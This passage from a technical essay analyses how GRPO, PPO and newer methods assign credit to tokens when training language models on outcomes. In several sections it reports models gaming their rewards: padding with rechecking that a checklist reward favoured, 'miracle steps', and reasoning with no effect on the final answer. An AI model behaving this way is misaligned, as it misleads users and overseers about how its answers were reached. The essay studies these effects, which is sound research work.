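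Adult birds provide more direct evidence. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that bursts of dopamine move from later parts of the song towards its start as the song matures. When they used light to suppress dopamine signalling at the start of the song, the adult song gradually deteriorated. Dopamine is therefore needed to maintain the song, and probably also to learn it.

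An animal's behavior tends to vary less as it learns, which gives it fewer chances to correct mistakes. Skinner's birds repeated their habits five or six times every 15 seconds, so the food nearly always came soon after a repetition. The food would have come just as often without the habits, but the birds rarely stopped long enough to learn this.

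## What language models learn when every token gets the same credit

Critics of outcome training expect it to teach language models pointless habits, like those of Skinner's pigeons. The best-known version of this criticism comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy said that a model may try several wrong approaches before it solves a problem, but "every single token gets upweighted", including those from the wrong approaches. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) similarly object that if one good step in the middle of an answer leads to success, GRPO reinforces the preamble and padding around it equally.

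The argument is that every token of a correct answer gets positive credit, some of those tokens are filler or mistakes, and training therefore teaches filler and mistakes. Both premises are largely true. Apart from clipping, GRPO does give positive credit to every token of a correct answer, and correct answers do contain mistakes. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separately judged each step of 1,000 solutions from the open model Qwen3-8B. They found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions that reached the right result, and 49.9% were right in solutions that reached the wrong one.

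The conclusion doesn't follow, because filler and mistakes also appear in wrong answers, where they lose credit. The counts that Xie and colleagues published can be regrouped to show this:

| | In correct answers | In wrong answers | Share in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | 1,578 | 1,622 | 49% |
| Wrong steps | 350 | 1,630 | 18% |

Wrong steps lost credit more than 80% of the time, while sound steps lost it about half the time. Part of this difference arises because hard problems produce more wrong steps and more failed answers, whereas GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same problem.

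### A mistake can earn credit and still become rarer

Suppose 1,000 answers to a problem reach the same point, and 300 of them drop a minus sign there. Sixty of those 300 still end correctly, perhaps because the model notices the error later. Of the 700 that keep the sign, 420 end correctly, so the overall success rate from this point is 48%.

With a baseline of 0.48, the mistake receives +0.52 in each of the 60 answers that are correct despite it and −0.48 in each of the 240 that are wrong. The correct answers reinforce the mistake, but the wrong ones outweigh them, for a total of −84. Keeping the sign receives a total of +84.

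GRPO's baseline also covers answers that never got this far, so it could be much lower. With a baseline of 0.1, the mistake receives +0.9 sixty times and −0.1 240 times, a total of +30. It now earns credit overall, just as the critics fear. But keeping the sign earns +350, and the probabilities of the two options must add up to 1. The net push on the mistake's logit is its own total minus its 30% share of the combined total:

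30 − 0.3 × 380 = −84

When every token gets the same credit, training reinforces a token on average only if it leads to success more often than the model's usual choices at that point. Filler that doesn't affect the outcome is, on average, neither reinforced nor discouraged. A mistaken attempt is reinforced only if making it leads to success more often than the alternatives, as it might when it rules out a tempting approach.

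### When filler and mistakes do gain

This defence is about averages, but each training step uses only a few answers. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out that even a token with no influence on the reward adds noise to the update, so filler that happens to appear in more of the correct answers is reinforced by that batch.

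The less a choice affects success, the more answers it takes to average out this noise. Suppose a model solves a problem about half the time and chooses between two equally likely continuations. If one continuation raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, its expected total push equals the typical random push after about 4 answers. A difference of 10 points takes about 100 answers, and a difference of 1 point takes about 10,000. If chance turns an irrelevant phrase into a habit, training does not, on average, undo it.

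Few answers reach a given point with exactly the same preceding text. Sullivan and Koller showed that when answers share an opening, GRPO directly compares their continuations. Once the answers diverge, the averaging of credit across them depends on parameters that the model uses in many contexts. What the model learns on one problem can therefore help with another, but the model can also apply it where it isn't useful. If double-checking improves results on hard problems, for example, the model may start to double-check sums that it never gets wrong.

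Clipping also disturbs the average. With a 20% limit, a token in a correct answer stops gaining probability at 0.012 if it starts at 0.01, but can rise to 1 if it starts at 0.9. Clipping can therefore hold back unusual good ideas more than established habits, including writing filler.

Some mistakes help a model get the right result. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *FAPO* that 20% to 40% of three models' correct answers contained an invalid step, such as a guess or a leap in the argument. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on outcomes, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. An outcome reward should lower that share only if flawed reasoning fails more often than sound reasoning.

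When Ding and colleagues instead treated correct answers with flawed reasoning as wrong, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher scores on the 2024 AIME. They infer that guesses and leaps in reasoning help a weak model find right answers but hold it back once it can solve the problems properly. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes six kinds of flawed but correct answer from a Qwen3-4B model trained on outcomes. In one kind, the miracle step, the right result appears with no intelligible connection to the text before it.

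*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports an apparently opposite result. It counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this stricter standard, a model with 32 billion parameters did better after outcome training than before it, whether it had one attempt at a problem or 1,024.

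The two findings are compatible. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70% while 30% of correct answers still come from flawed solutions, then correct answers with sound solutions rise from 28% to 49% of all answers, and those with flawed solutions rise from 12% to 21%. Outcome training would then be teaching the model to produce both kinds of solution.

A reward can also directly reinforce filler. Xie and colleagues tested a method that grades answers against a checklist and combines the marks into one score, which rewarded visible effort such as rechecking. In 48.1% of its answers on the 2025 AIME, the trained model kept rewriting and rechecking its steps, often without finishing. Even perfectly precise credit would strengthen this habit if the habit raised the score.

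### Why dividing by length changes what a model writes

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of this growth may come from the original GRPO formula, which divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer. Many people had taken the growth as a sign of increasingly sophisticated reasoning.

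In the earlier example with eight answers, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.77. After the division, each token gets −0.00077 in a 1,000-token wrong answer but only −0.000077 in a 10,000-token one. Shorter correct answers get a larger reward per token than longer ones.

This matters most when the outcome is already settled. Suppose a model has made an error it won't recover from and can either finish at 1,000 tokens or ramble on to 10,000. Without dividing by length, both choices get −0.77, and neither becomes more likely on average. With the division, finishing early gets ten times the penalty, so training does teach the model to add filler to answers that are going to fail. If the model has already secured the right result, the same division favours stopping.

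Liu and colleagues removed the division by answer length and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH. Under standard GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as improvement in the reward slowed. Under their modified version, Dr. GRPO, answer length grew less, and wrong answers on five test sets were much shorter at similar accuracy. But Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the length division.

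They found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not contain it. Most training software now weights all tokens equally, which largely removes the problem.

Longer answers may also contain more phrases such as "wait" and "Aha". Liu and colleagues found these phrases in DeepSeek's base model before any training on rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often, but the answers where it did so were not necessarily more accurate. Reconsidering could still help, because a model may do it most on the problems that are hardest for it.

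### The dispute over length, and the part played by λ

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) reject this account of GRPO in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a longer answer's penalty is summed over more tokens as well as divided by a larger number, so the total need not shrink. They propose instead that when an answer is wrong, the update makes the token that ended it less likely, which encourages the model to keep writing.

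Their objection is right about the answer as a whole, but the bias remains where the model chooses whether to stop. That choice is a single token whether the model stops or continues, and it carries a larger penalty if the answer ends there. Their alternative also leaves out the effect of the earlier tokens in a wrong answer. At each of those tokens the model chose not to stop, and penalising those choices makes stopping slightly more likely. With a uniform multiplier and no division by length, the two effects cancel on average.

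Fatemi and colleagues also prove that the first token of a short correct answer is usually reinforced more strongly than the first token of a long one. This result depends on the same division by length, so the two groups disagree less than they appear to.

Their analysis of PPO goes further, because it includes λ. Let T be the length of an answer and R the difference between its reward and the critic's last prediction. If the critic's predictions change little from token to token, the average loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is proportional to

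−R / (T(1 − λ)) for λ < 1

−R for λ = 1

plus an error term. With λ = 0.95 and R = −0.5, the formula gives 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.001 for a 10,000-token one, so a longer failure has a smaller loss. When R is positive, shorter answers have the smaller loss. At λ = 1 this dependence on length disappears, but the critic's errors can add up along the answer, which is why Fatemi and colleagues recommend a λ below 1.

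A smaller loss for long answers doesn't by itself mean that updates make them more likely, and the T in the formula again comes from averaging over the answer's tokens. But decay has its own effect on length. Suppose the critic always predicts 0 and the model always receives a reward of −0.5. A token that ends the answer gets the full −0.5, while a token that leads to 100 more gets 0.95¹⁰⁰ × −0.5, or about −0.003. Updates therefore discourage stopping far more than continuing. If the reward were +0.5, they would encourage stopping far more. Either effect lasts only as long as the critic's predictions are wrong.

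Fatemi and colleagues tested their account with PPO on four problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved. As answers grew longer, the loss fell. This fits their theorem, but a simpler bias from dividing by length could also explain it. With GRPO, all advantages on such problems are zero, so only the penalty for moving away from the original model still affected training, and answers collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens.

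They then used PPO to train two models on eight MATH problems, chosen because the models could sometimes solve them. Both models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy and average length in tokens before and after this training. The first three tests cover mathematics, and MMLU-STEM has multiple-choice questions in science, engineering and mathematics.

| Test | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B length | 7B accuracy | 7B length |
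|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Fatemi and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved or improved, but all six mathematics scores fell by one to three points. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of MMLU-STEM. The researchers also chose the model checkpoints partly for their short answers.

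Even so, the models lost little accuracy when they wrote roughly half as much, which suggests that much of the text was unnecessary. Training removed it even though the reward didn't identify which tokens were filler. Training on eight mathematics problems also shortened the models' answers to questions in other subjects.

### Reasoning that does not affect the answer

If a model would give the same answer whatever it wrote beforehand, its reasoning is irrelevant to that answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026, ICML) used two measures to test how often this happens.

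Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the written reasoning changes the model's answer. The experimenters cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k of the answer it originally gave. With p_T for the probability after the full reasoning,

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If a model is already 90% sure of its answer after the first token and stays at 90% throughout, CIR is zero.

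Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. The experimenters delete the answer from the text, then ask a second model, GPT-4o mini, to answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The measure is lenient because reasoning can score 1 with steps missing.

In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on outcomes in 40 kinds of puzzle, including geometry, matrix manipulation and small sudokus. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18. Gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (rank correlation 0.57), but not significantly with gains in CIR (0.17). Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

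They also trained the model to answer immediately, without reasoning. On puzzles where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, with accuracy differing by about five points on average. Where at least one measure had ended high, training with reasoning had an advantage of about 18 points. The low scores therefore seem to identify reasoning that the model did not need.

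Uniform credit does not, on average, improve text that has no effect on the reward, so such text should keep much of its original quality. Consistent with this, SR after training correlated strongly with SR before it (0.62). The declines need a further explanation. Perhaps the model learned to answer directly from the question, making reasoning it once needed redundant. That would lower CIR even if no token received the wrong credit.

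Yu and colleagues reversed the declines without changing how credit is spread over tokens. On eight puzzles with scores near zero, they first showed the model 64 worked explanations from a stronger model. After outcome training, CIR reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the explanations, and SR reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. In another experiment, they added CIR or SR to the reward, and both measures improved while accuracy stayed about the same. The added reward was still one number for the whole answer, so the original problem lay more in what the reward measured than in the even spread of credit over tokens.

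These results come from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, mostly on puzzles that such models can learn to answer directly. They are weaker evidence about long competition problems, where a model can rarely produce the answer without first working through the problem.

### Do eight answers give only two directions?

Mishra and colleagues studied what GRPO gains from sampling more answers. They trained Nemotron-4B, a model from the chip company Nvidia, on the school problems in GSM8K, with groups of two, four or eight answers. Every 50 steps, they put each answer's contribution to the gradient into one row of a matrix and calculated the matrix's effective rank,

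(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

where the σ's are the singular values, the sizes of the matrix's independent components. Eight equally strong, unrelated contributions would give 8, and eight contributions in a single direction would give 1. The result was about 2 for every group size. Mishra and colleagues conclude that each update moves the model in only about two directions, and they see uniform credit as the bottleneck.

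Mishra and colleagues did not measure a method with token-level credit, so they cannot attribute the low effective rank to uniform credit. A group of two answers has only two rows, so its effective rank cannot exceed 2. With eight answers, unequal advantages alone can lower the effective rank. If seven are correct and one is wrong, the advantages before division by the standard deviation are 0.125 for each correct answer and −0.875 for the wrong one. Even if all eight scores had equal length and pointed in unrelated directions, the effective rank would be only 3.5.

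Effective rank also differs from the number of directions in which the model moves. GRPO adds the rows together, so each question contributes one direction to the update. A component that all the answers share, such as a common format, can dominate the matrix but cancel in the sum, because the advantages add up to zero. If each answer contributed mostly independent noise, the rank for groups of eight would tend to be higher than 2, so a low rank is poor evidence that the update is mostly noise. In the same experiments, the model still learned faster with larger groups.

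Mishra and colleagues also argue that GRPO becomes biased in tasks with several rewards, because it credits each step for earlier rewards and uses a baseline from the start of the task. Both distort the estimate of a step's advantage, but neither depends on the choice made at that step. Like any valid baseline, they therefore affect the gradient's noise but not its average.

### What a final score can teach in principle

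Noise under GRPO does not show that final scores contain too little information to learn from. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared a learner that sees a reward for every step with one that sees only the total. They proved that the second needs not much more data, up to factors that grow as a power of the number of steps H. Their method first finds the step rewards that best explain the observed totals, then trains on those estimates. With n recorded attempts, the error in predicting a policy's average reward is at most proportional to

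√(H³ × C × log(N/δ) / n)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and C measures how well the data cover what the new policy would do. This bound permits a large cost. With everything else fixed, going from 10 steps to 100 could take up to 1,000 times as much data to guarantee the same error.

The proof assumes that the attempts come from a fixed policy and that the true reward function is among the candidates. Coverage is the harder condition for language models to meet. C is the largest factor by which the new policy raises the old policy's probability of reaching a given situation and taking a given action there. In a maze, many routes lead to the same junction, so C can stay small. In a text, the situation includes everything written so far, so C essentially has to cover whole answers, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. If a new model makes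 each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely.

The comparison is also narrower than the usual debate about checking each step, because Jia and colleagues define the total reward as the sum of the step rewards. When only the final result counts, every earlier step has a reward of zero, and the two kinds of data are identical. The theorem does not cover the different information supplied by a judge who marks a step as unsound even though the answer is right.

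Language models trained on outcomes also generate their own data as they learn. For this setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from total rewards under a related coverage condition. It also proves that the gap between outcome feedback and step feedback can be exponential, so the favourable result for fixed data does not carry over to every problem.

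Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical disadvantage of outcome feedback probably comes from the algorithms that use it. Their own method estimates each step's contribution before training the policy. GRPO makes no such estimate and relies on further sampling to separate the useful steps from the rest.

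## Decaying and selective credit for tokens

Developers can also give tokens unequal credit. The credit can fade with distance from the end of the answer, as it does at a synapse, or go mainly to tokens that seem important. Fading credit is a problem for long answers, because each step back multiplies the reward's direct contribution by λ. The table shows how much of that contribution remains.

| λ | 10 tokens back | 100 tokens back | 1,000 tokens back | 10,000 tokens back |
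|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

With PPO's λ at its usual value of 0.95, tokens more than about a hundred from the end get their credit from changes in the critic's predictions, mostly over the 20 tokens that follow each one.

Generalized advantage estimation averages many estimates of how well a choice turned out, some looking a few steps ahead and others much further. For the last few tokens, few steps remain, so all the remaining weight falls on the longest estimate. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting this imbalance substantially improved learning in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing game with a strong final reward, but this is weak evidence about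 text.

### Taking decay out of the critic's training

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) found that ordinary PPO failed to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy on AIME problems fell. The researchers traced the failure to two faults in the critic.

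One problem was the critic's starting point. Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which was trained to score complete answers. The copy gives unfinished answers low scores, so its predictions rise as the text grows, even if the reasoning gets no better. PPO then gives early tokens credit for the rise, and Yuan and colleagues blame this for the shrinking answers. To fix it, they first held the policy fixed and trained only the critic, on answers from that policy. About 100 steps of this critic training worked best. AIME accuracy early in the main training was then 30.1%, compared with 20.6% after 50 steps and 25.1% after 150.

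The other fault was decay in the critic's training targets. With λ = 0.95, the target for an early token includes almost none of the final reward and consists mostly of the critic's own later predictions, so the critic is trained largely on its own errors. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for these targets, which trains the critic to predict the actual outcome from every point in the answer. They kept λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages and called the combination VC-PPO.

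The reported AIME score rises from 5.6% with ordinary PPO to 49.0% with VC-PPO, but the PPO run had a length limit of about 8,000 tokens and the VC-PPO run had 16,000. At the shorter limit, VC-PPO reached 41.9%, which is still a very large improvement over ordinary PPO, and GRPO reached 35.8%.

They also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and only 29.4% at 1, so some decay helped the policy a lot. DeepSeek had found the opposite, with PPO doing much better at λ = 1 than at 0.95. The quality of the critic may explain the difference, since decay helps only if the critic's predictions are good. Open-Reasoner-Zero, another project from early 2025, avoided this dependence by using PPO with λ = 1.

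The evidence for removing decay from the critic's targets is weaker than it looks. Yuan and colleagues report 29.4% for a version without separate λs and treat the drop as support for separating them. But that version's scores on AIME and a set of science questions match those of the run with λ = 1 for both critic and policy. If the two are the same run, no published test combined a pretrained critic with decaying targets. The case for removing decay then rests on the argument about what the targets contain, which is strong when the reward is thousands of tokens away.

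In VC-PPO the critic plays the part of the light between lever press and food, so a short trace is enough.

### GRPO-λ and the reversed trace

GRPO has no critic, so it has no prediction errors to combine with a trace. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, tried to add a trace anyway. They started from the common equation, in which each token's prediction error δ_t multiplies a decaying sum of scores:

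δ_t × (s_t + λ s_{t−1} + λ² s_{t−2} + …)

In place of every δ_t they put A, the advantage of the whole answer. This changes the rule more than it seems to. In PPO, the errors along an answer add up to the reward minus the first prediction, so the outcome counts once, in pieces. In GRPO-λ, the full outcome counts again at every token. Token j takes part in its own trace and in the trace of every later token, so in an answer of T tokens its total credit is

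A × (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^{T−j}) = A × (1 − λ^{T−j+1}) / (1 − λ)

At λ = 0.99, the credit is about 100 × A for an early token in a long answer and exactly A for the last token. A synaptic trace with one signal at the end instead gives the last event the most credit and the first almost none.

Parthasarathi and colleagues defend the substitution with a proof that is supposed to limit how far the model's chance of success can fall below its starting value by a given token. The limit is the probability that an answer would have ended by then. This can hold only on average, because one wrong claim can ruin a particular solution long before it could have ended.

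They also tested a simpler "weight" version, which leaves out the traces and multiplies each token's own contribution by 1 + λ + λ² + …. The sum has one term for each token so far, so this version favours later tokens. Each version also has a second style, called "both", which uses a larger factor for tokens near the start of the answer when adding up the terms.

The table shows the resulting weights for a 256-token answer at λ = 0.99, before clipping. The last column shows the average published score on five mathematics tests across two 1.5-billion-parameter models and four training sets.

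| Method | First token | Middle token | Last token | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33.5% |
| Trace | 92 | 73 | 1 | 35.7% |
| Trace, "both" | 256 | 73 | 1 | 33.9% |
| Weight | 1 | 72 | 92 | 35.2% |
| Weight, "both" | 1 | 95 | 145 | 36.3% |

The plain trace version gives more credit to early tokens and the plain weight version gives more to late ones, in nearly opposite patterns, yet both beat GRPO by about two points. If tokens at one end deserved more credit, the version favoring the other end should have done worse than GRPO, so the gains must come mostly from something else.

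One possible explanation is that both versions of GRPO-λ limit the penalty for a wrong answer to −0.1, while GRPO does not. In the earlier example with three correct answers out of eight, each wrong answer would get −0.1 instead of −0.77, while each correct one would keep its +1.29. Another is the size of the weights, which average 64 in both plain versions. The penalty for moving away from the original model has the same coefficient as in GRPO, so it restrains the model much less. Parthasarathi and colleagues did find that their models moved further from the original.

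Chance is a third possibility. Of the 64 GRPO-λ runs on the two small models, 23 scored below the matching GRPO run, including all eight versions for one of the models trained on GSM8K. When λ was lowered from 0.99 to 0.98, the plain weight version's score fell from 35.2% to 30.9%, below GRPO's. Solving one more AIME problem raises the average of the five tests by 0.7 points.

The gains also varied on the larger models. Averaged over the training sets, the plain trace version raised a 3-billion-parameter model from 14.2% to 20.0% and a 7-billion-parameter model from 42.9% to 45.1%. The 4.5-point gain that Parthasarathi and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter model comes from one training set. The method needs no critic and took about as long to run as GRPO.

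These experiments provide little evidence about long reasoning, because training answers were limited to 256 tokens, or 768 for the largest model. Models that have learned from DeepSeek-R1, like those Fatemi and colleagues tested, normally write thousands of tokens on such problems. With a 256-token limit, they may learn mainly to keep their answers short enough to finish.

### S-trace and the most uncertain tokens

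The team that put PPO into trace form also tried to improve on GRPO-λ. Mou, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit Assignment*, propose S-trace, which lets only the most uncertain tokens collect credit through the traces of later ones. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the model is sure of the next token and grows as its probabilities spread over more options. If m_j is 1 for the 20% of tokens in an answer with the highest entropy and 0 for the rest, token j receives

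A × [1 + m_j (λ + λ² + … + λ^{T−j})]

With the chosen λ = 0.9, each uncertain token has a weight of about 10 and every other token has a weight of 1. The uncertain tokens, which make up a fifth of the answer, therefore have 71% of the total weight. A token's position affects its weight only near the end of the answer, where fewer later tokens remain to pass credit back.

S-trace also changes the effect of clipping. The trace version of GRPO-λ applies the clipping limit to a product of probability ratios from many tokens. At λ = 0.9, if every token becomes 3% more likely, the product reaches about 1.34 and exceeds a limit of 1.2, though no single token's probability has changed much. In S-trace, Mou and colleagues use the current token's own ratio, as GRPO does, and the method clipped fewer tokens. If clipping excludes a token, it can still receive credit through later tokens that are within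 the limit.

The latest version of the paper gives these results for Qwen3 models on AIME 2024. GRPO-λ appears without the limit on penalties.

| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.9% | 39.5% | 69.6% |
| GRPO-λ, λ = 0.9 | 33.2% | 46.1% | 57.9% |
| GRPO-λ, λ = 0.99 | 28.1% | 53.0% | not tested |
| S-trace | 37.2% | 56.6% | 58.6% |

GRPO-λ did worse than GRPO on the smallest model, better on the middle one and much worse on the largest. S-trace beat GRPO on the two smaller models but trailed it by 11 points on the largest, which has 8 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, however, S-trace beat GRPO at that size, 56.6% to 41.8%. Averaged over three tests, S-trace scored 49.2%, GRPO 46.6% and GRPO-λ 45.3%. S-trace's average gain of 2.6 points over GRPO is not strong evidence that it is better, because the results differ so much between two years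 of the same competition.

In a control experiment on the 4-billion-parameter model, Mou and colleagues chose the favoured tokens at random instead of by entropy, and the average over five tests fell from 64.7% to 61.1%. GRPO-λ, which favours all tokens, scored 60.6%, so most of the advantage over GRPO-λ came from choosing uncertain tokens.

Mou and colleagues also call GRPO-λ and S-trace "recency-based" and compare them with GSPO, which weights all tokens in an answer equally. They take GSPO's score of 57.8% as a sign that recency may help. But at λ = 0.9, GRPO-λ gives every token except the last 21 a weight between 9 and 10, and those last 21 get less. In a 2,000-token answer that is almost uniform credit, so the difference from GSPO must have some other source, such as the way each method clips.

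Both trace methods shortened answers faster than GRPO did. Mou and colleagues suggest that useless tokens collect near the end of an answer, where these methods give less credit. The weights could also affect length directly. The token that ends an answer has a weight of 1, while a token that continues it can have a weight of 10. The update therefore discourages continuing more strongly than ending when an answer fails, and encourages it more strongly when an answer succeeds, so the net effect on length depends on which answers fail.

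### Entropy, fresh continuations and masked tokens

The 20% in S-trace comes from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, a 2025 paper by Shenzhi Wang and colleagues, which argues that a minority of high-entropy tokens drives most of the learning. These tokens often occur where the reasoning could go in several directions. Using entropy takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But entropy, like the size of a token's score, reflects how uncertain the model was, not whether the choice mattered.

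VinePPO (2024) measures importance much more directly. It reruns the model several times from intermediate points in an answer and uses the success rates in place of a critic's predictions. This requires generating much more text, and Mou and colleagues consider it cumbersome for large-scale training.

The measurement is also noisy. With 128 continuations from a point where the model succeeds half the time, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points. The difference between two such points has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a step that changes the chance of success by one point can't be distinguished from noise.

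*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (OAR) seeks a measure of influence that takes less compute. One version replaces each token with a blank, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and measures how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change. A faster version adds a little noise to all the tokens and uses a single backward pass to estimate which matter most. Both versions then raise the weights of influential tokens and lower those of the others, keeping the total constant.

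The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for two 7-billion-parameter models, with answers of at most 1,024 tokens. The last column gives the time per update relative to GRPO.

| How the method weights tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Update time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (GRPO) | 51.3% | 57.3% | 1.0 |
| At random | 51.1% | 56.8% | not reported |
| By entropy | 52.5% | 57.9% | not reported |
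| By estimated influence, one backward pass | 53.2% | 59.2% | 1.4 |
| By influence, one token at a time | 53.7% | 59.5% | 4.2 |

Processing the blanked versions one after another instead of in parallel would raise the last figure to 18.7.

Random weights did about as well as equal ones, as expected, because a random weight is unrelated to whether the token helped and so does not change the update's average direction. The gains from weighting tokens by influence therefore depend on which tokens get more credit, not just on the credit being unequal.

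The results also depend on how strongly the method shifts credit. In a separate test of the faster version of OAR on MATH, only one of four settings beat GRPO, which assigns uniform credit and scored 75.8%. OAR scored 78.1% with a moderate threshold for raising a token's weight and 74.2% with a higher one. It scored 70.1% when it only lowered weights, and 61.3%, with unstable training, when it only raised them.

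To check whether the chosen tokens mattered, the researchers replaced single tokens in 500 answers with the model's second choice and let the model finish from there. They counted a token as decisive if replacing it made a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. Both versions of OAR found decisive tokens more reliably than entropy did.

Blanking out a token measures something slightly different from replacing it. Suppose a model picks a good substitution early on and then uses it in every line. If a program blanks out the first mention, the later lines still show the method, so the answer hardly changes, even though a different choice at that point might have led to a completely different solution. Masking is likely to miss such early decisions and to favour tokens that aren't repeated elsewhere in the text, such as a number in the final calculation.

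Influence also measures only how much a token affects the result, not whether it helped. If the result of a wrong answer depends heavily on one correct number, OAR penalises that number more than the words around it. Entropy is safer in that irrelevant choices still get no net credit on average, because it depends only on the text before a token. OAR doesn't guarantee this, because its weights depend on the token the model chose and the text that followed.

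### A critic that adds up evidence

A good critic would make most of these substitutes unnecessary, since its predictions would change where the chance of success changes. In *TPPO* (October 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues tested how well ordinary critics do this. They picked nine points in each answer, generated 128 continuations from each point, and compared the resulting changes in success rate with the changes the critic predicted. In one answer, the false claim that "The only solution is x=0" cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic raised its prediction by 4 points. Over a whole training run, the critic got the direction of change right about half the time, and its accuracy fell from 50.3% to 45.9%.

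Wang and colleagues redesigned the critic around a consequence of Bayes' rule. Let V_t be the chance of success before token a_t. Then

V_{t+1}/(1 − V_{t+1}) = V_t/(1 − V_t) × P(a_t | success)/P(a_t | failure)

The last factor is how often the model writes this token at this point in answers that succeed, divided by how often it does so in answers that fail. In the earlier example of a dropped minus sign, 480 of 1,000 answers succeeded, so the odds of success were 480 to 520, or 0.92. The mistake appeared in 60 of the 480 successes (12.5%) and 240 of the 520 failures (46%), a ratio of 0.27. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.25, or a 20% chance of success, which matches the 60 successes among the 300 answers with the mistake.

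Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the critic outputs one number for each token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. An ordinary critic makes a separate prediction at each point. This critic still learns only from final outcomes and needs no extra answers or marked steps. Its numbers are not guaranteed to match the true ratios, but each one affects every later prediction, so the outcome helps to train all of them.

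With eight answers per problem, TPPO averaged 41.6% accuracy on seven mathematics tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 34.6% for PPO and 35.4% for GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model, TPPO averaged 45.9%, PPO 37.5% and GRPO 38.5%. With a single answer per problem, where GRPO has no group to compare, TPPO still beat PPO by 7.5 points on the larger model. TPPO also helped in programming tasks. These gains are much larger than those of GRPO-λ or OAR, but the methods can't be ranked directly because the experiments differed in models, data and length limits.

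It is unclear whether better credit for particular steps produced the new critic's large effect on the model. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics on the same fixed policy, the new design got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same training loss. The improvement is small partly because the reference is noisy, so even a perfect critic would sometimes appear wrong. But the new critic also predicted the level of success more accurately at every position they tested. At λ = 1, a token's credit is the reward minus the current prediction, so a more accurate prediction reduces noise even if the critic cannot identify which step made the difference.

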